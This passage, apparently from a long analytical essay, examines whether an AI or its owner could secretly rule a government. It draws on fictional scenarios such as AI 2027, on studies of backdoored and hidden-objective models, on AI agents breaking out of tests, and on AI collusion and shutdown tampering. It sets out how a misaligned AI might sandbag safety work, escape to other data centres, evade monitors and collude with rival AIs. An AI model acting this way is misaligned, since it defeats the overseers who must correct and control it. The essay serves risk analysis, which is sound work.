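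Still, the plot needs only a small number of people to adopt AI quickly. The 535 members of Congress, the cabinet and the highest-ranking officers come to about 600 people, in a government with more than two million civilian employees. They can open a chatbot on their own phones, as ministers in Sweden and Britain did. Average adoption across the civil service is therefore a poor guide to how soon the people at the top could start listening to an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to carrying out those people's decisions, which still requires factories, weapons and agencies.

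### One adviser or many

Competing advisers protect a government only if they really are separate. A simple calculation based on Fisher and colleagues' mayors shows why. Assume that a mayor gives four advisers equal weight, and that the money moved is proportional to the share of slanted advice:

effect = full effect × share of advice that carries the slant

| The mayor's advisers | Share with the slant | Money moved |
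|---|---|---|
| Only the slanted AI | 100% | 8.4% |
| The slanted AI and three independent people | 25% | 2.1% |
| The same, but two of the three repeat what the AI told them | 75% | 6.3% |
| Four AIs with the same slant | 100% | 8.4% |

The third case is the most worrying because the mayor would think that three advisers had reached the same conclusion independently. In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone with access to Agent-5 uses it, including people who are supposed to check one another. Both forecast scenarios therefore depend critically on the assumption that most officials use one system, or several with the same slant.

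Governments used more than one AI system in 2026. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several American companies were competing for the lead. An official who suspects one company's model can ask another's. Kristersson, for example, uses both ChatGPT and Le Chat. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went to court. The Pentagon got six months to switch even though other companies' models were available, so dropping even one of several systems takes time.

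Separate products can also give the same advice. Microsoft's Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so an official who checks Copilot against ChatGPT may be asking nearly the same system twice. Different companies' models often agree too. When Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, the rates matched a crude formula that divided America's trade deficit with a country by its imports from that country, then halved the result. According to the AI Futures Project, four popular AI models recommended much the same method when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied having used AI. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

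A model can shift people's views in one direction even if nobody has tampered with it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on little-known political issues that liberals tend to favour.

An accidental slant like this could lead many governments into the same mistake, but it wouldn't put anyone in charge of them. Covert rule requires a slant that keeps serving one AI or one owner as circumstances change. Models from competing companies would share such a slant only if someone had corrupted them all or the AIs were cooperating. The notes to *AI 2027* recommend giving broad groups of people access to the same capabilities, so that no faction has a much better adviser than the rest. A secret ruler would want the opposite, and could get it with an AI so far ahead that officials saw no point in consulting another,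 or by persuading the government to shut down competing AI companies, as the CEO does.

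## Keeping the control secret

Whoever steers a government through its AI adviser also has to hide this from the people who could stop it. Those people differ greatly from story to story.

Tegmark's Omegas have the most to hide. In the text Nautilus printed, they have carefully encouraged their colleagues to see them as dreamers who are always decades away from success. On the weekend of the launch, their families believe they are on a company retreat. The Omegas expect that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut them down or steal their code. In the AI Futures Project's two main stories, by contrast, everybody knows the AI exists, and only its goals or its loyalty are secret.

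| Who might find out | Omega story | *AI 2027* race ending | CEO scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's builders | Are in on the plan | Suspect its goals but can't prove it | Don't know whom it serves |
| Other staff | Think the team is decades from success | See a brilliant product | A few help the CEO under a pretext |
| Rivals | Don't know the AI exists | China's AI works it out and makes a deal | Suspect the CEO and demand an audit |
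| The state | Doesn't know the AI exists | Trusts the AI's advice | Sets up oversight too late |
| The public | Doesn't know the AI exists | Reads a warning, then stops worrying | Learns slowly, at a pace the AI chooses |

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, only about ten human researchers with access to the secret work are responsible for making sure the AI has the right goals. They understand the AI best, so they should be the hardest to fool. Copies of an older model, Agent-3, also check everything Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much cleverer than them.

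### Clues that change nothing

All of these plots leave clues. Byerley's inquiry starts with a late canal and a surplus of steel. The Omegas' films set off rumours of a powerful AI, and commentators notice that the news channels have an agenda. Investment firms find that trading programs that used to work now do worse than a simple index fund, as if somebody kept outguessing them. Tegmark mentions that the consortiums buying news channels "later turned out" to belong to the Omegas, so somebody must eventually have traced part of the network, but this has no consequences in the story.

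Real investors faced a similar puzzle in August 2007, when many American funds that traded by computer lost heavily within a few days for no visible reason. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated the funds' typical strategies and concluded that at least one large fund had probably been selling its holdings in a hurry, but they couldn't tell which. Tegmark's investors could likewise work out that a very good trader had entered the market, but not who it was.

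Silence can also be a clue to a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The clues in *AI 2027* are much stronger, but they still don't stop the AI. When Agent-3 adds random noise to Agent-4's workings, Agent-4 does better at some safety research, which suggests that it has been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Other tests suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks don't call for it. Each result could be a quirk, but the pattern worries the safety team, which writes a memo. Somebody leaks the memo to the New York Times, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain's leaders, and the committee votes to carry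 on. The company ignores the team's later memos, as it already does many other warnings. By 2028 the people who predicted disaster are mocked because none has happened.

Agent-5 therefore doesn't need perfect secrecy, as long as the people in charge doubt the evidence. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, similarly argues that a real plot may survive an accusation if most of the relevant people don't believe it or feel unable to do anything about it. For example, Lloyd Jowers said that he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A jury in a civil case brought by King's family agreed, but the government dismissed the story and the press paid little attention. Hagen uses the case to argue that a confession may settle nothing, without claiming that Jowers was telling the truth.

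### How long a group can keep quiet

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a secret lasts is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Suppose that N people know the secret, that each has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that a single leak ends the conspiracy. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of exposure. If the number of insiders stays constant, the chance that the secret is out by year t is

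L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The US National Security Agency ran its internet surveillance programme PRISM for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. The US Public Health Service left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, with untreated syphilis for 25 years after doctors knew penicillin would cure them. The FBI knew of serious faults in its forensic laboratory's methods for six years before Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist there, made them public.

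Grimes counted all 30,000 of the National Security Agency's staff as insiders, which gives a p of about four in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people, gives nearly the same figure. The FBI case, with 500, gives a p 60 times higher.

At the lowest p, 50 insiders who keep a secret for five years have about a 0.1% chance of exposure. For 100,000 insiders the chance is about 81%. The first figure might describe the Omegas themselves, and the second what would happen if they told 100,000 journalists at their news channels. A higher p changes the picture completely. The table shows the chance of exposure within five years, with an illustrative 1% a year in the last column for people who aren't used to keeping secrets:

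| Insiders | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.000245 (FBI case) | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% | 99% |

A secret government would also have to stay hidden for a long time. Even using his lowest estimate of the chance that a member leaks the secret in a given year, Grimes calculates that a group wanting to keep its risk of exposure to 5% could have about 2,500 members if the secret had to last five years, but only 125 if it had to last a century.

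The original paper's graphs wrongly showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died. A plot that has been exposed can't become secret again, as Robbins (2017) notes in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. Grimes (2016) fixed the mistake in *Correction* by adding up the risk over time, so the curves now only rise. The formula for a constant number of insiders is unchanged, and so are the paper's main conclusions, which depend on it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version.

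Even after the correction, the formula treats a yearly probability as a rate, so no group, however large, can have more than a 63% chance of exposure in its first year. Using each person's chance directly gives 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), which is about 87% instead of 81% for the 100,000 journalists. The two versions agree for small groups.

### Nobody knows the chance of a leak

A much bigger problem is that p is close to a guess. Hagen objects that Grimes counted whole agencies, though far fewer people could have known the secret. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, p would be 100 times higher, and 50 Omegas would have about a 10% chance of exposure in five years. Robbins argues that ordinary people leak secrets much more often than Grimes's lowest figure implies.

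Other errors could make the estimate too high. Grimes could only use conspiracies that had been exposed, and nobody knows how many stayed secret. He admits this might bias p upwards, but thinks the generous headcounts more than make up for it. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their results in medical journals, so they were mainly hiding the truth from the men in the study.

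The model is therefore a poor guide to any particular plot, but its comparison between large and small groups is more reliable. When the risk is low, the risk is almost exactly N × p × t, so halving the number of insiders halves it whatever p is. A small group can also choose its members more carefully, as the Omegas' chief executive does, which should lower p.

The Omegas fear governments more than the press, so a leak to a government would ruin their plan even if no newspaper heard of it. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of its workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public learned of the project only after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had known for years from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

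### Replacing human accomplices

Rulers have always needed many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently capable AI would remove this need. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, and develop weapons without employing anyone who might talk. He could also order these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then do the same to their successors, without any other human knowing. The paper says this depends on AI far more capable than what existed in 2025.

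In the CEO scenario, the CEO is the only human conspirator. The employees who give him the access he needs think they are helping with a security investigation. The AI Futures Project considers whether a small group would have a better chance than one man, since more conspirators could access more of the company's systems and would leave fewer colleagues to blow the whistle. But powerful AI might make human allies largely unnecessary.

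By Grimes's formula, a lone insider with the high p of the FBI case has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret within five years. In the *AI 2027* race ending, no human knows the secret, so N is zero and the formula gives no chance of exposure. That is clearly too low, because Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which AI makes the main danger to the secret.

Staff who don't know whom they serve are safer than accomplices, because they have no secret to give away. Grimes agrees that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception count towards N. But unwitting staff can still discover the secret. The philosopher M Dentith, whose objection Hagen discusses, points out that none of the three men who exposed the scandals Grimes studied was a conspirator. Snowden was a contractor who came across the surveillance programme, Peter Buxtun learned about Tuskegee through his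 job at the Public Health Service, and Whitehurst uncovered fraud in which he had no part. Similarly, the CEO's helpers don't know about the coup, but they remember that he asked for unusual access, and one of them might mention it to an investigator years later.

AI accomplices could also reveal the secret. Agent-5 runs as 400,000 copies, and if each were as likely to leak as one of Grimes's human insiders, the secret would probably be out within a year. But copies of one model are not independent. If they all have the same goals, either very few or very many of them will confess. Investigators could also put the same question to fresh copies thousands of times, in different words and settings, which they can't do with people, and one careless answer might expose all the copies.

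### Setting an AI's goals and checking them

The CEO scenario depends on two premises, which the AI Futures Project labels (A) and (B). Premise (A) is that developers learn in time how to give an AI the goals they want. Premise (B) is that checking an AI's goals remains harder than setting them, so nobody catches the coup in progress. The check could fail because the AI recognises or sabotages the tests, or because the company never runs tests that would have worked.

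According to the scenario, many people in the industry seem to believe both claims, especially at the leading companies. Safety researchers there are more doubtful about (A), and the project's own view is that it may well be false.

The project admits a tension between setting a goal and being unable to inspect it, but this is less serious if the two premises are about different people. Whoever trained a model knows what went into the training, while an inspector may see only the finished model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to behave well until a certain cue appeared and then to misbehave. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which the researchers knew about because they had put it there. But responding to a cue is much simpler than serving one man's interests in every situation, so this is weak support for (A).

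A 2025 experiment at Anthropic bears more directly on (B). Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could study the model's inner workings and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Access seems to matter a great deal, so the second way a check can fail, when a company doesn't allow proper tests, is at least as important as the first.

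Taking the premises as separate questions gives four outcomes:

| | Nobody can check an AI's goals | Inspectors can check them |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers can set an AI's goals** | The CEO rules in secret | Inspectors find the secret loyalty |
| **Developers can't set them** | The AI rules, and the CEO may think that he does | Inspectors find that the AI is misaligned |

Secret rule is possible in both outcomes on the left, so it depends on (B). Premise (A) mainly decides whether a human or an AI ends up in charge. The CEO can't be sure which it will be, and the AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty might deter people from attempting a takeover. It also thinks a CEO takeover becomes less likely if (A) turns out to be hard, because the government might then have to coordinate a slowdown and would watch the companies more closely.

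The project thinks a concerned government could prevent secret loyalties, and that this would be easier than preventing misalignment in general. It recommends monitoring that no employee can tamper with, built in independent layers so that no single person or AI understands the whole system. Forethought adds that a company's security should hold even against its own senior executives. Both sets of measures have to be in place before AI systems become good at hiding their goals.

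### What inspectors could establish in 2026

By late 2026, checks on an AI's goals were still unreliable. Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or only taught it to do well on the tests.

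Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts by a company to argue that its own models are safe. It argues that severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty, as low. But if a model did have pervasive hidden misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument relies heavily on models not having this misalignment. The report lists among its limitations that models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

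METR, the evaluation group, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

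Outsiders have begun to look inside AI companies, but largely on terms the companies agree to. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. METR had more companies to compare earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part.

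METR found no AI ruling in secret and thought a catastrophe unlikely, but its main reason for thinking so stops applying as models become more capable. That is worrying in the case of covert rule, because Agent-5 and the CEO's AI are both far too capable for that reason to apply.

### Break-ins that came to light months later

In 2026, several AI agents did things without their developers noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Their instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

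Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what the models did, and disclosed them in July. The search had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found the missing records and in them a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then ran a much wider search:

- Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.
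- It flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%.
- Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the same four cases and no others as serious.

OpenAI has also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and attacked other systems. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

Anthropic's four cases are poor evidence that AI can keep a secret, since the models left full records and believed they were in an exercise. They do show how long such records can sit unread in a company's files. Anthropic didn't notice a January break-in for about seven months, until staff were preparing material for an outside evaluator. The wider search was too large for people to carry out, so Anthropic had to rely on one of its own models to judge the others. That works if the reviewing model is honest, but in *AI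 2027* a dishonest model, Agent-4, helps to monitor its own successor.

### Watching data centres from outside

Outsiders can roughly estimate a data centre's computing capacity without its owner's help. In *AI 2027*, diplomats considering a treaty on AI are reassured that large data centres are hard to miss. Epoch AI is one of the groups that estimate the capacity of real ones from public records. Cooling equipment in satellite images is especially useful, because computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Huawei has little reason to help such groups, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

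This would be a problem for the Omegas, who build a series of large computing sites that run mostly on solar power. A 100-megawatt site that ran day and night on solar power alone would need roughly 400 megawatts of panels in a sunny place, covering about 8 square kilometres. Analysts could add up the sites and ask why companies that nobody had heard of owned so much computing power. They couldn't tell from the images what the computers were doing, and the local staff couldn't tell them, because they think they run an ordinary cloud business. But the Omegas would struggle to invent enough customers for a business of that size, and a journalist who looked for the customers might find none.

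Satellite images would not expose Agent-5 or the CEO's AI, because both run in data centres that OpenBrain openly owns and a disloyal AI needs no more buildings or electricity than a loyal one.

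## Rival AIs and the need for a lead

Satellites and inspectors may miss a disloyal AI, but a rival AI of similar ability might recognise what it was doing. The rival could warn people, give officials better advice or fight for control itself. An AI that rules in secret therefore has to be far ahead of every other AI or have their cooperation.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) gave the usual name, "singleton", to a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom adds that a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, which would make it "virtually undetectable"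 in daily life.

A singleton can form when one group makes a breakthrough and uses its lead to stop everyone else from catching up, as Tegmark's Omegas do. It can also form when all the powerful parties come to want the same things and so act as one. Asimov's four Machines are an example, since they all obey the same law.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace (2014) summarizes the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7* and defines the term as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Some past technology projects Bostrom examined led the next one by a few months to a few years.

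Whether a lead of that length is decisive depends on how much changes during it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. But the United States did not take over the world in the four years after 1945 when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

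Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest section of KatjaGrace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. AI companies have grown a lot since then, and OpenAI's revenue and losses in the third quarter of 2026 imply that it spends about $84 billion a year. A company with that budget would have to become about 120 times more productive, or perhaps 180 times after allowing for growth in the world economy, which is still a huge jump.

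A covert ruler also needs something slightly different from a decisive strategic advantage. It may need a longer lead than an open conqueror, because a rival much too weak to win a war could still expose it. On the other hand, it can use other people's armies. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started the AI Futures Project, suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

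### Stories with and without rivals

In the text Nautilus printed, the Omegas join the project because they are convinced that if they don't build an AI like Prometheus first, someone less idealistic will. Oddly, nobody else builds one in the years it takes them to win over the world. They keep their improved computer hardware secret to avoid helping competitors, but secrecy wouldn't stop a company that was already close behind. Tegmark doesn't say whether Prometheus sabotages other AI projects or the Omegas buy them.

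In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China's leading company, DeepCent, has its own AI, DeepCent-2. It is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, when Agent-5 is already the trusted adviser of most senior American officials. Yet DeepCent-2 is the only one that really understands the situation, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military to build up against the other's.

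In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose to end the arms race they have created by having both countries replace them with Consensus-1, an AI that the two design together. Consensus-1 supposedly wants America and China to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. Once it is running, no rival AI is left to expose it.

The AI Futures Project's scenario from early 2026 has more competition and a different outcome. OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. They all rush products to market. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it run faster, and four patients die. The deaths turn the public against AI and make the government much more willing to act when researchers warn that OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned.

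Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and it joins forces with Agent-4 instead of reporting it. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work together throughout DeepCent's research, so that neither can easily betray the other. When the White House shuts Agent-4 down in America, DeepCent decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 escapes to data centres around the world before DeepCent has finished. It publishes itself online and invites dozens of governments to run it. Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan are among those that accept.

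By December, Agent-4 and the improved Deep-2 control many weapons, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10%. An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start the war they were hoping for. They then contact Elara-3, the AI of the merged Elaris and NeuroMorph, and threaten to use everything they have unless it makes a deal. Elara-3 is loyal to its makers. The three AIs agree to divide outer space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

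A public treaty on AI arms control hides this bargain. The world shuts down about 90% of its AI computing power for several months, then gradually restarts it on new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that in this version enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space. The plan works, and Deep-2 and Agent-4 leave Earth. An American-led world government replaces the Chinese one that trusted Deep-2, and people settle the quarter of space left to them.

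Kokotajlo commented that this seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought America might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a third world war. The scenario's author is also more optimistic about aligning AI than the rest of the team, which is partly why one company succeeds at it. Still, the effect of close competition on the plot is believable. No AI can wait quietly while officials come to depend on it, because a better AI may be weeks away.

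### Two years against eight days

The plots take much longer than the leads their main characters have, except where the writer left rivals out:

| Story | Lead over the nearest rival | Time the plan takes |
|---|---|---|
| Omega story | No rival appears | About two years before the main persuasion campaign, then a series of elections |
| *AI 2027* race ending | Two to three months | More than six months until officials almost always follow Agent-5's advice |
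| Early 2026 scenario | One month | Agent-4 never gains enough control to rule |

Real leads in late 2026 were short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 on an index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead was equal to roughly four months of progress. By 17 November, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

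In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The Omegas would need a lead at least eight times as long just to begin their main campaign. A government that distrusted its usual AI could also check that AI's answers by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

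Benchmarks can understate the gap between two models. Fable 5.2, for example, did clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work. But even if the true gap was several months, no company's public model had a lead close to the Omegas' two years.

### How a short lead could grow

The most important gap may be between models that nobody outside the companies can test. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March 2027 but sells the public only a smaller version, starting in July. America's allies discover that they have been seeing obsolete models. Real companies also hold models back. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company had better filters against misuse. The longer such pauses last, the less people will be able to tell from public test scores who is ahead.

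Companies also differ much more in computing power than in benchmark scores. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and DeepCent has 10%. The American government has a plan to raise OpenBrain's share to 50% by giving it other companies' data centres. A company with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so it may pull ahead even if its rivals know all its methods.

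AI that speeds up AI research makes this worse. KatjaGrace summarises Bostrom's argument that if progress is accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. *AI 2027* gives enough figures for a rough calculation. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's AIs multiply the speed of its research by 25 and DeepCent's by 10. At OpenBrain's speed, two months are worth up to 50 months of ordinary research, and the gap widens by 15 more every month:

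gap after t months = 50 + (25 − 10) × t

After half a year, the gap would be 140 months, or nearly 12 years of ordinary research. This figure overstates the difference in ability, because the multipliers apply only to improvements in methods, and AI progress also depends on computing power, which grows no faster than before. In the scenario, DeepCent is still only three months behind by November, a longer lag than before, but Agent-5 is already superhuman and DeepCent's AI is not.

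The real speed-up in November 2026 was much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimated a multiplier of 1.7, which would make a three-month lead worth about five months at the old pace, not twelve years. If the multiplier reached 25 at one company before its rivals noticed, short leads on public benchmarks would be a poor measure of the danger. The stories of a lone ruler therefore depend on a fast, uneven acceleration that had not happened by the end of 2026.

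### Whether AIs would collude

If no AI gets far enough ahead of the others, secret rule requires several AIs to cooperate against people. Economists have studied a small version of this problem, in which pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues put two simple learning programs in charge of competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They still learned to charge high prices, and their profits were typically 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior.

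Something similar may have happened at German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked at areas with two competing stations. In an early version of their study, profit margins didn't change when only one station seemed to have adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both had.

Language models need far less practice to arrive at high prices. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's, and within 300 rounds they were charging well above the competitive price. The models' written plans included avoiding a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let AI sellers in a simulated auction send each other messages and found that this made them collude more, though some models colluded more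 readily than others.

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a version of its vending machine test in which AIs compete for the same customers. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that everyone charge the same prices, and its three competitors agreed. But when they asked it where to buy stock, it sent them to expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones to itself. One would expect Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 to behave in roughly the same way, colluding with each other and cheating each other at the same time.

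AIs also sometimes protect one another without any obvious reward. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in staged situations where one AI's work could lead to another's shutdown. Some gave the other AI better marks than it deserved or interfered with the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown mechanism about 15% of the time when the other AI had been uncooperative towards it, and almost always when the other AI had been cooperative. Such behaviour could undermine plans to have AIs from different companies monitor each other.

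These results put collusion between AIs in the top grade of evidence, but only over small stakes and mostly in simulations. Keeping prices high is an easy kind of cooperation, because each seller can see at once if the other cheats, and there is always another round in which to punish it. The theory of repeated games expresses this as a condition. Suppose that two players each get R a round when both cooperate and P when neither does, and that a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets T. If one cheat ends cooperation for good, cooperating pays as long as the chance of another round, δ, is at least

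δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the usual values of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this comes to 0.5. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of this game with language models, collecting nearly 32,000 decisions. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, which should have made cheating the better strategy, Google's models mostly cheated while OpenAI's kept cooperating. AIs from different companies may therefore misjudge each other, and one that keeps cooperating could lose badly to one that cheats.

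For two AIs dividing the world, the payoff for betrayal (T) is enormous, and an AI that wins outright may never face another round. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about Agent-4 and Deep-2, whose best policy would be to cooperate until one of them can seize power alone. Collusion over prices is therefore evidence that AIs might begin to cooperate against people, but it is poor evidence that they would keep their promises once one of them could win.

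### A treaty between two AIs

In the early 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 at first stay together because they depend on each other. Agent-4 needs Deep-2's influence in Beijing, and both would lose to the United States if they split up. Elara-3's side insists on physical checks as well, so inspectors watch data centres and engineers cut the fast cables between chips, which makes it impossible to train a new AI. These checks are expensive and work only while people keep paying for them.

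AIs might also be able to trust each other in a way people can't, by reading each other's programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can make cooperation safe even in a game played only once. A program can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise cheat". Two copies of that program will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But a modern AI consists of billions or trillions of numbers that no one can read in this way, and two AIs from rival companies are not identical. In the scenario, Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other with access to each other's memories, and the human experts find the results ambiguous.

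*AI 2027* avoids this problem by replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor that neither controls. Once Consensus-1 runs everything, neither AI has to trust the other's promises. The changeover is risky because either side could still cheat. The AI Futures Project explains that a side that cheats after replacing 30% of its AIs would have to fight those replacements as well as everything the other side has.

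This protection is weaker when the two sides are unequal. Suppose that one side has s times as much computing power as the other, that strength is proportional to computing power, and that the stronger side cheats after replacing a share x of its AIs. It then has s(1 − x) on its side and sx + 1 against it, so it still has the advantage as long as

x < (s − 1) / (2s)

If the sides are equal, cheating never gives an advantage. If OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power and DeepCent has 10%, OpenBrain could gain by cheating until it had replaced a quarter of its AIs. If the split were 50% to 10%, that point would come at 40%. The weaker AI should therefore insist that the stronger one go first, but the stronger one has little reason to agree.

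Building the successor is harder still. The AI Futures Project says that designing a superintelligence to carry out a treaty is impossible today, but expects it to be easy once someone has worked out how to align one. Even then, each AI would have to be sure that the other hadn't planted a hidden loyalty in the design. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no practical test of its behaviour will reveal. For some simple types of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the whole model. Two AIs might avoid this by supervising every step of the training together, but they would have to trust the hardware they used.

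Nobody has demonstrated anything close to this. Researchers can combine two models into one, train a new model on the answers of both, or train a model to follow a written set of principles. But they can't prove that the resulting model will keep to a bargain when it is much cleverer than they are. In the early 2026 scenario, even the AIs aren't entirely sure that they have succeeded.

This deal could also undermine the secrecy it is supposed to protect. If AIs find a reliable way to check each other's goals, people could use it to check the AIs' goals too. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works out how to give its successor the goals it wants, and hides the solution by making its research too confusing for people to follow. DeepCent-2 would have to understand the method to trust Consensus-1, so both AIs would need to keep it secret from their own developers.

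### What a rival could tell people

A rival AI that refused to cooperate could help people a great deal by finding the flaw in slanted advice, spotting hidden instructions in another AI's code, or designing a test that human researchers wouldn't have thought of. Companies have already tried examining each other's models, though not models capable of running a government in secret. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and published what they found.

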